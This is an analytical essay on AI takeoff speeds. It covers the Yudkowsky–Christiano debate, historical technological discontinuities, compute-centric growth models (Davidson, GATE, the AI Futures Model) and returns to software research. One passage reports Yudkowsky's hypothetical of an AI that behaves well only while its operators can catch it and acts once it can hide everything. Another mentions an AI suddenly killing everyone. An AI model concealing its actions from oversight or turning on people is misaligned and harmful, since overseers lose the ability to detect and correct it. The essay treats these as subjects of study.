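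Yudkowsky's later statements moved further from his 2008 position. In 2008 he had called a gradual takeoff a "keyhole" that a self-improving AI was very unlikely to pass through. By 2013 he included it as one of three regimes, under the name "intelligence combustion". He still expected the explosive regime, but he now treated the returns an AI gets from reinvesting its gains as the central unknown. This is much closer to the kind of question Hanson had wanted him to answer in Oxford. The reactor argument in his 2025 book with Soares does not depend on a sharp threshold or a single winner.

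## Whether a sharp threshold rules out a gradual approach

Paul Christiano expected AI to speed up economic growth enormously, but not without warning. In his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that weaker AI would transform the economy before anyone built the most powerful systems. Yudkowsky replied that a system just short of a threshold may exist only briefly and achieve very little.

### A test in doublings of world output

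Christiano called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff by this definition requires growth of 19% a year for four years, several times the current rate.

The test keeps Hanson's unit of measurement, the doubling of world output, but it applies equally well if growth follows a smooth hyperbola instead of a series of distinct modes. With Roodman's preferred estimate, each doubling takes 68% as long as the one before. Doublings of about 4, 2.8, 1.9 and 1.3 years then come before the first that takes less than a year, so the takeoff is slow by this test.

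Hanson forecast that output would be doubling every year within three years of first departing from normal growth, which is probably a fast takeoff by this definition. If the growth rate rose by a constant percentage throughout those three years, output would increase by only about 60% in the four years before the first one-year doubling began.

The research group AI Impacts applied the same four-to-one ratio to past economic growth in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020). It found only two doublings that were not preceded by a sufficiently gradual one, the first between 10,000 and 4000 BC and the second between 4000 and 3000 BC. The industrial revolution counts as slow by this measure. Both exceptions are weak precedents for a fast takeoff, because output estimates for the early farming era are little better than guesses.

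Smooth technical progress doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff by this test. A reply to the post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is the sum of AI and human output. If AI output triples every year, the economy first doubles in one year when AI output grows from 100% to 300% of human output. The table extends this calculation to other growth rates, with human output held constant.

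| Yearly growth in AI output | AI output when the first one-year doubling begins (% of human output) | Growth in total output over the previous four years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 200% | 185% |
| 3-fold | 100% | 98% |
| 4-fold | 50% | 50% |
| 10-fold | 12.5% | 12.5% |

A takeoff is slow if the last column reaches 100%. The tripling row falls just short of that, but ordinary growth in human output would make up the difference. In the bottom row, AI output follows a smooth exponential curve, yet the economy grows by an eighth in four years and then doubles in the next year. So the economy can change abruptly without a threshold in the technology.

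### Why weaker systems should matter first

Christiano's argument for a slow takeoff has roughly three steps:

1. Before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one.
2. The slightly worse AI would increase economic growth and military power almost as much.
3. People will see this coming and invest heavily, so they will build and use the worse AI as soon as it is worth the cost.

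He gave a financial version of the third step. Suppose a project can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been profitable for someone to spend half as much on a less powerful AI that could still transform the world, and to earn money from it in the meantime.

Human evolution looks like a counterexample, since chimpanzees have brains much like ours and have never built anything like a power station. Christiano answered that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for that kind of usefulness. AI developers do try to make their systems useful, so the systems' usefulness should improve more steadily.

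He likewise argued that AI will be mediocre at recursive self-improvement before it is great at it. That argument is compatible with a sharp threshold, provided developers spend a long time just below it and systems at that level already accomplish a lot.

### Yudkowsky's reply

On 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky went through the essay passage by passage in an online chat, then argued with Christiano directly. In the transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he accepts that weaker systems come first but thinks this proves very little. He wrote that there had been an almost critical pile before Fermi's critical one, but only "one hour earlier", and that earlier nuclear systems had little net power output. He also repeated his contrast between values of k just below and just above 1, this time using 0.999 and 1.001.

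Yudkowsky is right that "before" could mean an hour, but the pile is a misleading guide to how much happens below the threshold. Suppose people keep supplying improvements to AI, and each improvement leads the AI to make k more. As in a subcritical pile, the total is then 1/(1 − k) times what people supply, which is twice as much at k = 0.5, ten times as much at 0.9 and a thousand times as much at 0.999. The almost critical pile produced little because it multiplied a tiny natural supply of neutrons, whereas human AI research is already a large effort. Yudkowsky's comparison starts at 0.999, by which point most of the change that Christiano expected would already have happened. How gradual the change would seem depends on how long k takes to rise from about 0.5 to 1, and the pile provides no evidence about that.

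Yudkowsky's other examples don't depend on k. He objected most strongly to the second step of the argument, because a precursor with 95% of the technology may have far less than 95% of the effect. No cryptocurrency developed a year before Bitcoin with most of its ideas had a tenth of its transactions. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would have reason to behave well, since its operators would catch it if it didn't, while one that could hide everything might act at once. A small gain in ability would cause a large change in behaviour. This objection is better than the pile example because it explains why a system just short of the threshold would do nothing noticeable.

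He also doubted that weaker AI would show up in economic statistics. He argued that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and that regulation caused most of the remaining delay. He expected world output to keep growing by about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone, with no intermediate period of very fast growth.

### Investment, competition and the crossover

Christiano answered that AI should overtake human researchers when it can improve AI roughly as fast as they can. If human-led progress doubles AI's capabilities in about a year, AI would overtake people long before it could double them in ten seconds. He imagined AI first making the whole field twice as productive, then doubling its productivity again after perhaps six months, and again after another three. Similarly, if one system could go through an intelligence explosion in a day, an earlier system could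 probably have done it in a month and would have got there first.

This argument depends on people using the earlier systems, which investment and competition make more likely. When many well-funded groups work on the same technology, they quickly find the easy improvements, and each further step is small compared with what the field has already spent. Christiano estimated in 2021 that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research. He expected spending to reach trillions by the time AI became transformative.

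Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, was a counterexample. Yudkowsky considered it a break in the trend. When they continued the discussion on 20 September, joined by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, Christiano said fast progress had been possible because people had invested so little in Go before. In his view, a large laboratory can leap ahead of individual programmers, but it can't easily leap ahead of an industry that has already spent trillions.

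Yudkowsky replied that total spending doesn't matter if the decisive project is outside the areas that get most of the money. The first pile and bomb came from a small part of military research, and the Wright brothers' aeroplane from a small part of transport. He accepted that powerful AI might come from the most crowded part of the field, but he wouldn't assume it. Christiano said that a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI in AI research and then changed their minds. He would also move towards Yudkowsky's view if research spending went from $100 billion over the field's entire history to $1 trillion in a single year.

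One of Christiano's predictions tested the assumption about competition. He estimated that the chipmaker Nvidia was selling its processors at a tenfold markup, and expected rivals to erode it. Nvidia instead became one of the most valuable companies in the world. Its chips improved generation by generation, as he would have predicted, but its lead lasted much longer than he expected. Steady progress in a field therefore doesn't ensure that competitors keep up.

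Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find a bet that would distinguish their views and resolve before the end of the world. Yudkowsky agreed that 10% growth in world output in a year, clearly caused by AI, would look like the start of Christiano's scenario, though it was also compatible with his own view. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky claimed credit for past surprises without saying in advance what would count against him. This is a fair criticism of Yudkowsky's theory as a forecasting tool, but a takeoff without early economic signs could still happen.

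Christiano was not certain either. In a later online discussion, he put the chance of a one-year doubling without an earlier four-year doubling at about 30%, and the chance of the more extreme takeoff Yudkowsky expected at 10–20%. The difference affects what people should do now. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that someone who expects a slow takeoff has less reason to settle every technical detail beforehand and more reason to prepare to influence governments and companies during it.

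### Counting jumps in the history of technology

Each man thought the history of technology supported his view. AI Impacts had already investigated how often progress jumps, in a project that began in 2015 and reached its main results in 2020. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers collected about ninety suggestions of possible jumps by asking people online, offering a bounty and searching for pictures of abrupt graphs, then studied cases for which they could find data. Because they were deliberately looking for jumps, their results are at best an upper bound on how common jumps are.

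They measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a technology has been improving by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. If a new invention takes it to 800, that is 100 years of progress in 5, or a discontinuity of 95 years. The researchers counted anything over ten years as a discontinuity and anything over a hundred as a large one. They called a discontinuity robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it.

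AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives these totals for 38 trends:

| | All discontinuities | Large | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Events that caused them | 63 | 29 | 10 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 12 |

The ten events in the last column include the first Egyptian pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and the first nuclear weapons. Large jumps therefore do happen, and Yudkowsky was right not to treat smooth progress as a law. But large, robust jumps accounted for only about 14% of the total progress in an average trend, even though the researchers had picked trends that seemed likely to have them. Neither of the two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, had a discontinuity of more than ten years.

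The size of a jump can depend heavily on the curve one expects. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. Grace (2020) points out in *Discontinuous progress in history* that warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. If AI progress is hyperbolic, an advance that looks like a jump to someone extrapolating an exponential may be close to the trend.

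A threshold can produce a sudden jump in one measure while the underlying technology improves steadily and in public. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. When one did in 1919, it averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Intercontinental missiles caused a similar jump in 1957, because a ballistic missile has to travel extremely fast to reach another continent. Grace thinks that someone who followed the trend in rocket speeds could have predicted that jump.

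Jumps were also much more common in features of products, such as the size of a ship, which averaged 4.6 discontinuities per trend, compared with 0.7 for everything else. The three trends that came closest to measuring overall value had none, though they were also the hardest to measure. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be most continuous on the measures people care about most, because people search hardest for improvements there. That would support Christiano, but three trends are very little evidence.

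A commenter on Astral Codex Ten objected that after any advance, one can find some measure on which progress looks smooth. The objection is a good reason to distrust explanations of AlphaGo that rely on a measure chosen afterwards. It applies less to Christiano's definition of takeoff, since he named world output in advance.

### Mechanism, performance and economic effect

Fission is the usual example of a technological jump, but a technology can jump in its mechanism, its performance or its economic effect, and in the history of fission these jumps did not happen together. The mechanism jumps when, for example, a reaction starts to sustain itself. Performance can be measured by quantities such as the energy an explosive releases per kilogram. The economic effect includes what people can get for their money.

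The mechanism changed when Fermi's pile passed the critical point, but the pile produced only half a watt and had no immediate effect on the economy. Reactors did not supply electricity to a public grid until the 1950s. Yudkowsky's remark about the almost critical pile is therefore incomplete, because the critical pile didn't produce useful power either.

The power of explosives per unit of weight jumped in 1945. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives had gone from roughly 0.5 to 2 times the power of the same weight of TNT, which is two doublings. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki reached about 4,500 times, or eleven more doublings. At the old pace, these would have taken over 5,000 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses a slightly different trend and estimates that the jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

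The size of this jump comes mainly from the energy in nuclear reactions rather than from the chain reaction. Grace (2015), in *What’s up with nuclear weapons?*, estimates that nuclear reactions typically release about a hundred thousand times more energy by mass than chemical ones. The threshold may explain why nobody built a feeble version first, since a bomb needs a critical mass of material to explode at all. A commenter disputed this because engineers can make nuclear weapons with very small yields, though a reply noted that even these may be powerful for their weight. *observed patterns around major technological advancements* adds that the physics of a supercritical mass didn't by itself make the bomb sudden, because the United States also had to expand uranium and plutonium production enormously.

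Cost did not improve in the same way. AI Impacts compared the price of explosive energy equal to one ton of TNT, in 2014 dollars:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Nuclear bomb, 1946, cost of one more | $16,800 |
| Nuclear bomb, 1946, including development | $111,000 |
| Planned US weapons, 2013 | $400 |

The conventional prices cover only the explosive, not the rest of the bomb, so the comparison is rough and somewhat biased against nuclear weapons. Even so, it shows no clear gain in explosive energy per dollar at first, despite a jump in performance equivalent to thousands of years of earlier progress. Nuclear weapons became much cheaper later.

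The bomb also shows that Christiano's argument about investment fails when competitors have not yet recognised the opportunity, because competition cannot make progress gradual until they do. Physicists began to think such a weapon plausible only around 1939, so nobody had invested in it earlier. The United States then spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars to build it within a few years.

World output is also a poor measure of some of the effects that matter most. In August 1945 two bombs destroyed two cities and changed the military balance between states, without first causing unusually fast economic growth. Christiano used output as a rough indicator of AI's wider effects, including military ones, and this may work well if companies sell each new system widely. But if a developer keeps its best system secret, or regulators delay its use, the system could become dangerous before it affects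 economic growth much.

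## Takeoff modelled through computing power and automation

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much AI systems would achieve before the strongest ones arrived, but neither had a way to calculate it. Tom Davidson developed one for Open Philanthropy in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He asked how many years would pass between the point when AI could readily take over 20% of cognitive tasks and the point when it could take over the rest.

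He weighted each task by what people earned for doing it in 2020. By "readily" he meant that organisations would find the change profitable and could make it within a year. There also had to be enough computing power to replace everyone who did the task. This measures what AI could do rather than what it has done, so it would include a powerful system even if regulators or a secretive developer kept it out of the economy.

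### From computing power to automated tasks

Davidson's starting point was effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If better algorithms let developers train the same system with a tenth of the computing power, each operation is worth ten of the old ones. His calculation then goes as follows:

1. He guessed that training an AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take about 10^36 operations with the algorithms of 2020. The largest training run so far had used about 3 × 10^24.
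2. He guessed that an AI able to do 20% of tasks would need 10,000 times less, or 10^32 operations. He called this difference the effective FLOP gap, after the floating-point operations that computers use for arithmetic.
3. The effective compute in the largest training run equals software efficiency, times operations per dollar, times dollars spent. He estimated how fast each of the three would grow.
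4. As effective compute rises, AI does more of the work of improving software and chips, and also makes the economy larger. All three quantities then grow faster.

The gap in the second step was one of the inputs that mattered most, and Davidson had little evidence for it. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took about 300 times as much computing power to train as GPT-2. After comparing the two models, he guessed that two more jumps of that size might be enough, which implies a gap of about 90,000. He got a smaller gap, about 100, by "extrapolating heroically" from human brains, since people with 10% larger brains score about five IQ points higher. This second estimate is probably too low, because people's abilities vary less from task to task than an AI's do. He thought anything from 10 to 100,000,000 was plausible.

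Davidson assumed that investors would "wake up" once AI could do about 6% of tasks. World spending on AI chips would then double every three years, and the share of those chips used in the largest training run would triple each year until it reached a limit. Spending on research would also rise. He estimated from past data that each doubling of cumulative research spending had produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar, but only 1.25 doublings of software efficiency.

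| Calculation | Years from 20% to 100% of tasks |
|---|---|
| Simple estimate, human investment only | 8 |
| Full simulation, human investment only | 12 |
| Full simulation with AI automation | 5 |
| Median of 10,000 simulations with varied inputs | 3 |

Including AI's own contribution makes takeoff about two and a half times as fast. Takeoff took under ten months in a tenth of the 10,000 simulations and more than twelve years in another tenth. Davidson then widened this range to allow for sudden jumps in ability and for practical delays that the model left out. He put a 10% chance on takeoff taking less than four months and a 10% chance on it taking more than twenty years.

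In the model, if the requirement for full automation stays the same, a wider gap makes takeoff slower but brings full automation sooner. This is because AI reaches the 20% level, and so starts helping with research, earlier.

Davidson agreed with Christiano that progress would probably be continuous, and put only about 6% on a large jump around the human level. But he replied that continuous progress could still be very fast. In his model's median results, world output is doubling every 8.4 years when full automation is five years away. The doubling time falls to 2.4 years when it is two years away, and to 0.7 years when it is one year away. Interpolating between these figures gives growth of roughly 85% in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins. Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff requires 100%, so the simulated takeoff narrowly counts as fast. However, the model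 includes no delays in putting AI to use, and Davidson considered its output figures too high.

The full *Takeoff speeds report* predicts that a couple of doublings of world output will each be three or four times as fast as the one before. In Roodman's data, no doubling since 5000 BC has been more than 2.7 times as fast as the one before.

### The forecasts and what happened

Davidson's median date for AI that could automate all cognitive tasks was 2043, which now looks too late. His simulations with a much lower training requirement, about 10^31 operations, gave a median of late 2033. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), computing power and algorithms both improved faster than he expected, and with updated inputs his model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

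Two of those inputs account for much of the error. Davidson assumed that software efficiency had been doubling every two and a half years. He knew this was cautious, since most measurements in particular fields suggested a doubling time of one to two years. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has fallen by two-thirds a year since 2012. By that estimate, software efficiency triples each year and doubles in under eight months.

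They also cite a finding that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. In Davidson's 2023 forecast, spending on chips and performance per dollar would each double in about three years once investors recognized AI's economic potential, so the computing power bought each year would double in about eighteen months. The first figure measures total stock and the second measures yearly purchases, but that difference doesn't explain a gap this large.

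His three-year takeoff is harder to check, because nobody can directly observe the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate. Recent growth in the effective compute used in training makes it look less extreme. Forethought estimated in 2025 that this compute had been doubling about every three months, or growing 16-fold each year. At that pace, developers would cross a 10,000-fold gap in a little over three years even without help from AI.

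### Why machine labour can speed up growth

Davidson's model rests on an older idea in growth economics. An economy can build machines as fast as it can save the money for them, but new workers take about two decades to raise. Economists call capital, unlike labour, an accumulable factor. Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed a later model of this kind, described AI as making labour accumulable too, through "digital workers".

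Suppose a third of all income goes to the owners of machines and the rest goes to workers. If the number of machines doubles while the workforce stays the same, output rises by only about 26% (2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26). The next doubling requires twice as many new machines and again adds about 26%, so investment in machines alone brings less and less growth.

If machines can also do the workers' jobs, doubling the machines doubles output. An economy that reinvests a fixed share of its output will then grow exponentially as long as it has enough land and materials. If machines also do research, each one becomes more productive as their number rises. Output can then more than double whenever the number of machines doubles, and growth becomes faster than exponential. Machines here take the place of people in Kremer's loop between people and ideas.

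Davidson's model adds a mechanism to Hanson's comparison with farming and industry. Hanson estimated the speed of takeoff from the size of past speed-ups, while in Davidson's model it depends on the cost of chips, the share of output that people reinvest and the returns to research. Davidson thought his treatment of automation was perhaps most similar to a model that Hanson published in 2000.

The same theory explains what could hold growth back. In 2017 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones studied an economy that automates both production and research. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), they found that AI could in principle lead to infinite growth in a finite time, but that the sectors hardest to improve still limit growth. When some tasks become very cheap, people spend a larger share of their money on the ones that haven't, so further progress in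 the cheap tasks adds less to growth. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who used it to explain why services such as live music become relatively more expensive over time.

### An economy with half its tasks automated

Suppose that 100 people do 100 equally important tasks, one each, and that AI then takes over 50 of the tasks. The people move to the other 50, so each of those tasks now has two people and twice as much gets done. If AI also doubles the output of its 50 tasks, total output doubles. By the same reasoning, automating a share x of the tasks multiplies output by 1/(1 − x).

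Developers might run far more AI workers than that. Extra AI labour raises output further, but by less and less, because the 50 human tasks don't speed up. How much it helps depends on how well more of one task can make up for less of another. Under Davidson's best guess, ten times as much AI labour on the automated half raises output from 2 times its original level to 4.6 times, and even an unlimited amount raises it only to 8 times. On the same guess, the upper limit is 1/(1 − x)³ when a fraction x of tasks is automated.

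| Share of tasks automated | Output if AI only keeps pace | Output with unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 100% | In proportion to the number of AI workers | No limit from human tasks |

At 90% automation, ten people work on each remaining task, and the two estimates differ by a factor of 100. Where the result falls between them depends on one number, for which Davidson had only "weakly-relevant" evidence. At 100%, no human tasks remain to limit output, so ten times as many AI workers produce ten times as much.

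That last row leaves out physical equipment. In Davidson's full model, some tasks need machines that neither people nor AI can replace. His "wild guess" was that unlimited AI workers with no additional equipment would raise world output only about six-fold but speed up chip research about 100-fold. In software research, the equipment is the computing power available for experiments.

The formula 1/(1 − x) has the same form as 1/(1 − k), the multiplier in a subcritical pile. The causes are different, since moving people to other tasks isn't a chain reaction, but the curve supports both sides of the dispute over thresholds. Christiano was right to expect large effects well before full automation, because AI that does half of all tasks at least doubles output. But going from 90% to 99% multiplies output by at least ten, so Yudkowsky was also right that a system just short of complete can achieve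 far less than a complete one. The model has a range of partial automation instead of one critical point, and how abrupt takeoff seems depends on how quickly AI passes through that range.

The table gives levels of output, and a higher level doesn't imply lasting growth. If automation stops at 50%, output approaches its new ceiling and growth slows again. Growth stays fast only if AI keeps taking over new tasks. For example, if the share of tasks left to people halves every year, output at least doubles every year.

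Davidson and colleagues make a similar argument in reply to economists who expect the tasks still done by humans to limit growth. They agree that these bottlenecks are important, but find that fast enough automation can outpace them. In a simpler version of their model without bottlenecks, explosive growth becomes possible once AI does just 13% of the tasks in every sector, including research. The threshold is sharp, like the pile's, because above it each dollar spent on running AI returns more than a dollar of output. As with the pile, growth can still be slow just above the threshold, and the model economy may take many decades to explode.

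The 13% figure shows how much the assumption about bottlenecks matters. Looking for the threshold in actual statistics would be a mistake, because the paper does not regard the real economy as free of bottlenecks.

### GATE and the AI Futures Model

Later modellers extended Davidson's work in two directions. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, had helped program his simulation and went on to model the whole economy in more detail. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", focused on research inside AI companies.

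Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous (GATE) model has three linked parts, described in Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025). The first turns investment into effective compute, the second turns effective compute into automated tasks, and the third turns automated tasks into economic output, part of which is reinvested. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), takes the gap between slight and full automation from Davidson and assumes that each tenfold increase in effective compute across the gap automates the same additional share of tasks.

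GATE differs from Davidson's model mainly in how it handles investment. Davidson assumed that spending would grow at certain rates, a solution he called "hacky". In GATE, an imaginary planner chooses the level of world investment that makes people as well off as possible over time. The planner knows in advance how automation will unfold, unless the user switches on an option that adds uncertainty.

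Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that with the model's standard inputs, economic growth can pass 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. The model's planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 50 times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had committed to their Stargate data centres. Potlogea and Ho considered the model's forecast of 23% growth in 2027 "extremely unlikely".

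They then added three obstacles to GATE: developers captured less of the benefit of their research, investors were unsure how much AI could automate, and workers whose tasks were automated never moved to other tasks. Growth still reached 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks. This is good evidence that rapid growth in GATE doesn't depend on leaving out these obstacles, but it is much weaker evidence about the world, because all the versions share a basic structure that badly mispredicted investment. Potlogea and Ho suggest that the world may be investing too little in AI, but they also admit that they don't know why predicted and actual investment differ so much.

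GATE can't represent a local takeoff because a single planner makes all the decisions, so there are no rivals to outgrow. Software also can't advance rapidly on its own, because its efficiency could rise many thousand-fold in a year only if the entire economy grew by more than 1,000% that year.

The AI Futures Model is narrower and goes further into the details of research. It follows the leading AI developer through three stages:

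1. AI takes over all of the developer's programming. The modellers estimate when this will happen by extending the trend in time horizons, which are the lengths of the programming tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people.
2. AI comes to match the best human researchers in "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them.
3. AI does all the research and improves itself, until it is far better than the best people at nearly every cognitive task.

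Splitting programming from research taste improves on a single list of tasks. Faster programming lets a developer set up experiments more quickly, but the number of chips still limits how many it can run. Better taste gets more out of each experiment. Whether the third stage speeds up by itself depends mainly on whether AI's taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. In some simulations the stage takes months, and in others the acceleration stops until the developer gets more computing power.

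The model includes growth in computing power but doesn't let AI speed up chip production or the wider economy. With inputs from Eli Lifland, one of its authors, the model gave a 43% chance that AI would go from the first milestone to the end of the third stage within three years. He raised this to 60% by judgement, largely because the model omits these feedback loops.

### Software, chip technology and chip production

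GATE and the AI Futures Model therefore leave out different parts of the same process. Forethought offers a way to connect these parts by asking which feedback loops AI would have to close for progress to accelerate. In a software explosion, AI does all the research on algorithms and training. In what Forethought calls an AI-technology explosion, AI also does the research of chip designers such as Nvidia and of the companies that develop chip manufacturing. In a full-stack explosion, AI and robots also build and run the factories and mine the raw materials.

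Progress accelerates if doubling the inputs to a loop more than doubles its output. The odds below are Forethought's rough estimates, which ignore obstacles such as regulation and war. The last column shows how much effective compute could increase before technology reaches physical limits.

| Type of explosion | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 50% | 10^12 times |
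| AI-technology | about 75% | 10^18 times |
| Full-stack | about 90% | 10^23 times |

The slowest loop, in which robots build more robots and factories, is the most likely to accelerate. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, and with even slightly better designs they can build more than twice as many. Software research might not accelerate, depending on how quickly good ideas run out. But the software loop could start first, because the work is entirely digital and AI companies can collect all the data they need from their own staff. Chip research is more varied, needs physical experiments, and relies on expertise that people learn through apprenticeship.

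The feedback loops also add to one another. If software progress speeds up for a while and then stalls, the chip loops could still cause an explosion some years later, so evidence against a software explosion is not evidence against takeoff in general.

The number of loops affects whether takeoff would be local. To meet Yudkowsky's condition for pulling ahead, a company would have to do most of the research it depends on. A company with enough chips could do this in a software explosion, but no company could in a full-stack one. Forethought expects a software explosion to begin in the United States. An AI-technology explosion would probably also involve Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies are part of the chip supply chain. In a full-stack explosion, China and the Gulf states might play a large part because they have strong industry and looser regulation.

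Yudkowsky's picture of takeoff thus resembles the software loop, and Hanson's resembles the full-stack loop, so each could be right about the loop he had in mind. But a rival can copy an algorithm much more easily than a chip factory, so a software explosion would stay local only if the leader kept its discoveries secret or had far more chips than anyone else.

### Guesses as inputs

Critics object that these models derive precise results from inputs that are largely guesses. The modellers acknowledge this. Davidson described his own probabilities as "massively in flux", and the AI Futures Project writes that only some of its inputs have a basis in data and the rest are "intuitive guesses".

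The results can be extremely sensitive to such guesses. Thomas Kwa of METR, the organisation that measures AI's time horizons, counted 33 adjustable numbers in the AI Futures Model. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), he notes that changing one of them could move the date of fully automated programming from 2028 to 2049. That number determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, and he doubts that anyone can define time horizons well enough to estimate it.

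The structure of a model can matter as much as its inputs. When the AI Futures Project replaced the model behind "AI 2027", it pushed back its median date for automated programming by three to five years. The new modelling changed the modellers' views more than all the new evidence about AI since the first version did. Part of the change came from fixing a bug, and part from allowing for diminishing returns to research, which the old model had left out by mistake.

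Economists' forecasts of AI's effect on output vary widely. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 2% to US output over ten years. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) attributes the variation to different assumptions about how many tasks AI can do, how fast it spreads and whether it speeds up innovation.

The AI Futures Project replies that people who forecast without a model are also guessing, but less openly. A model shows which assumptions lead to a conclusion, and readers who disagree with an input can change it on the project's website. The modellers don't fully trust the results either, and adjust them by judgement. Epoch AI likewise advises reading GATE's results as a description of how the process might work, not as precise predictions. Its *Impact Report 2025* (2025) says that GATE still needs calibrating against real data.

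Potlogea and Ho add that some critics fault GATE for leaving out robotics and the slow spread of technology, while others fault it for leaving out a software explosion. Criticism from both sides doesn't show that GATE is about right, because large errors in opposite directions needn't cancel. A better test is whether a conclusion holds in a model built differently. Kwa's version has only 8 adjustable numbers. It never reaches full automation, and extra AI labour can't make up for unfinished human tasks. Even so, AI does more than 99% of AI research by the early 2030s in most of his simulations. This gives some support to the general conclusion, though Kwa based his model on the AI Futures Model and chose its inputs by "educated guesses" from similar sources.

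The reply about openness is the stronger one, and Davidson's 2043 forecast supports it. Anyone can replace the inputs that made the date too late with better measurements and get a new answer, but Yudkowsky's k can't be corrected this way because nobody has measured it. Estimates of how partial automation affects research, however, are much harder to correct than estimates of growth in computing power. Kwa wanted to test his model on earlier years but concluded that he probably couldn't, because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

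## Returns to software research as a threshold condition

Nobody has measured Yudkowsky's multiplication factor for AI research, but growth economics has a related number that people can estimate from past data, the returns to software research (r). r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If AI did all the software research on a fixed stock of chips, progress would accelerate with r above 1 and slow down with r below 1.

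### Deriving the condition

The threshold comes from an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research effort turns into better technology:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

For AI, A is software efficiency, L is research labour, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The two exponents stand for two obstacles:

- λ, usually at most 1, measures how well researchers can work in parallel. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make only 52% more progress, because they partly duplicate one another's work.
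- β, which is above 0, measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same researchers improve software at half the percentage rate once it is four times as efficient.

While people do the research, software efficiency (A) keeps improving at a steady percentage rate only if the number of researchers (L) grows fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of the problems. This happens when λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A. The ratio r = λ/β therefore equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of L. For example, if efficiency doubles every year while the research workforce doubles every two years, r is 2.

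Now suppose that AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so research labour is C·A, where C is the computing power available to run them. Putting this in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, this is again the general growth equation dA/dt = c·A^p, with p = 1 + λ − β. The percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises as software improves if λ > β (equivalently, r > 1). Better software brings more researchers and harder problems, and progress accelerates if the extra researchers more than make up for the added difficulty.

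Toby Ord gives the same derivation in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* but uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. The threshold is 1 in both cases, but other values don't match. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2 in the sense used here and 1.1 in his.

Ord also points out that the equation describes growth in the number of AI researchers, not in their intelligence, so he calls the result an "efficiency explosion". He considers it something of a lower bound, since AI could also use some of its research effort to make itself smarter.

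### Just above and just below the threshold

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.1, or about 7%. Each doubling therefore takes 0.933 times as long as the one before, and after ten doublings the doubling time has halved. Swapping the two values gives r = 0.83. Each doubling then takes about 7% longer than the one before, so after ten doublings the doubling time has doubled.

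The table shows how long software would take to improve in each case if the first doubling took six months.

| Improvement in efficiency | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1,000-fold (10 doublings) | 45 months | 60 months | 84 months |
| 1,000,000-fold (20 doublings) | 67 months | 120 months | 251 months |

In the first column, the equation reaches infinity after about seven and a half years. But the first few doublings look similar in all three columns, and a thousandfold improvement takes less than twice as long just below the threshold as just above it.

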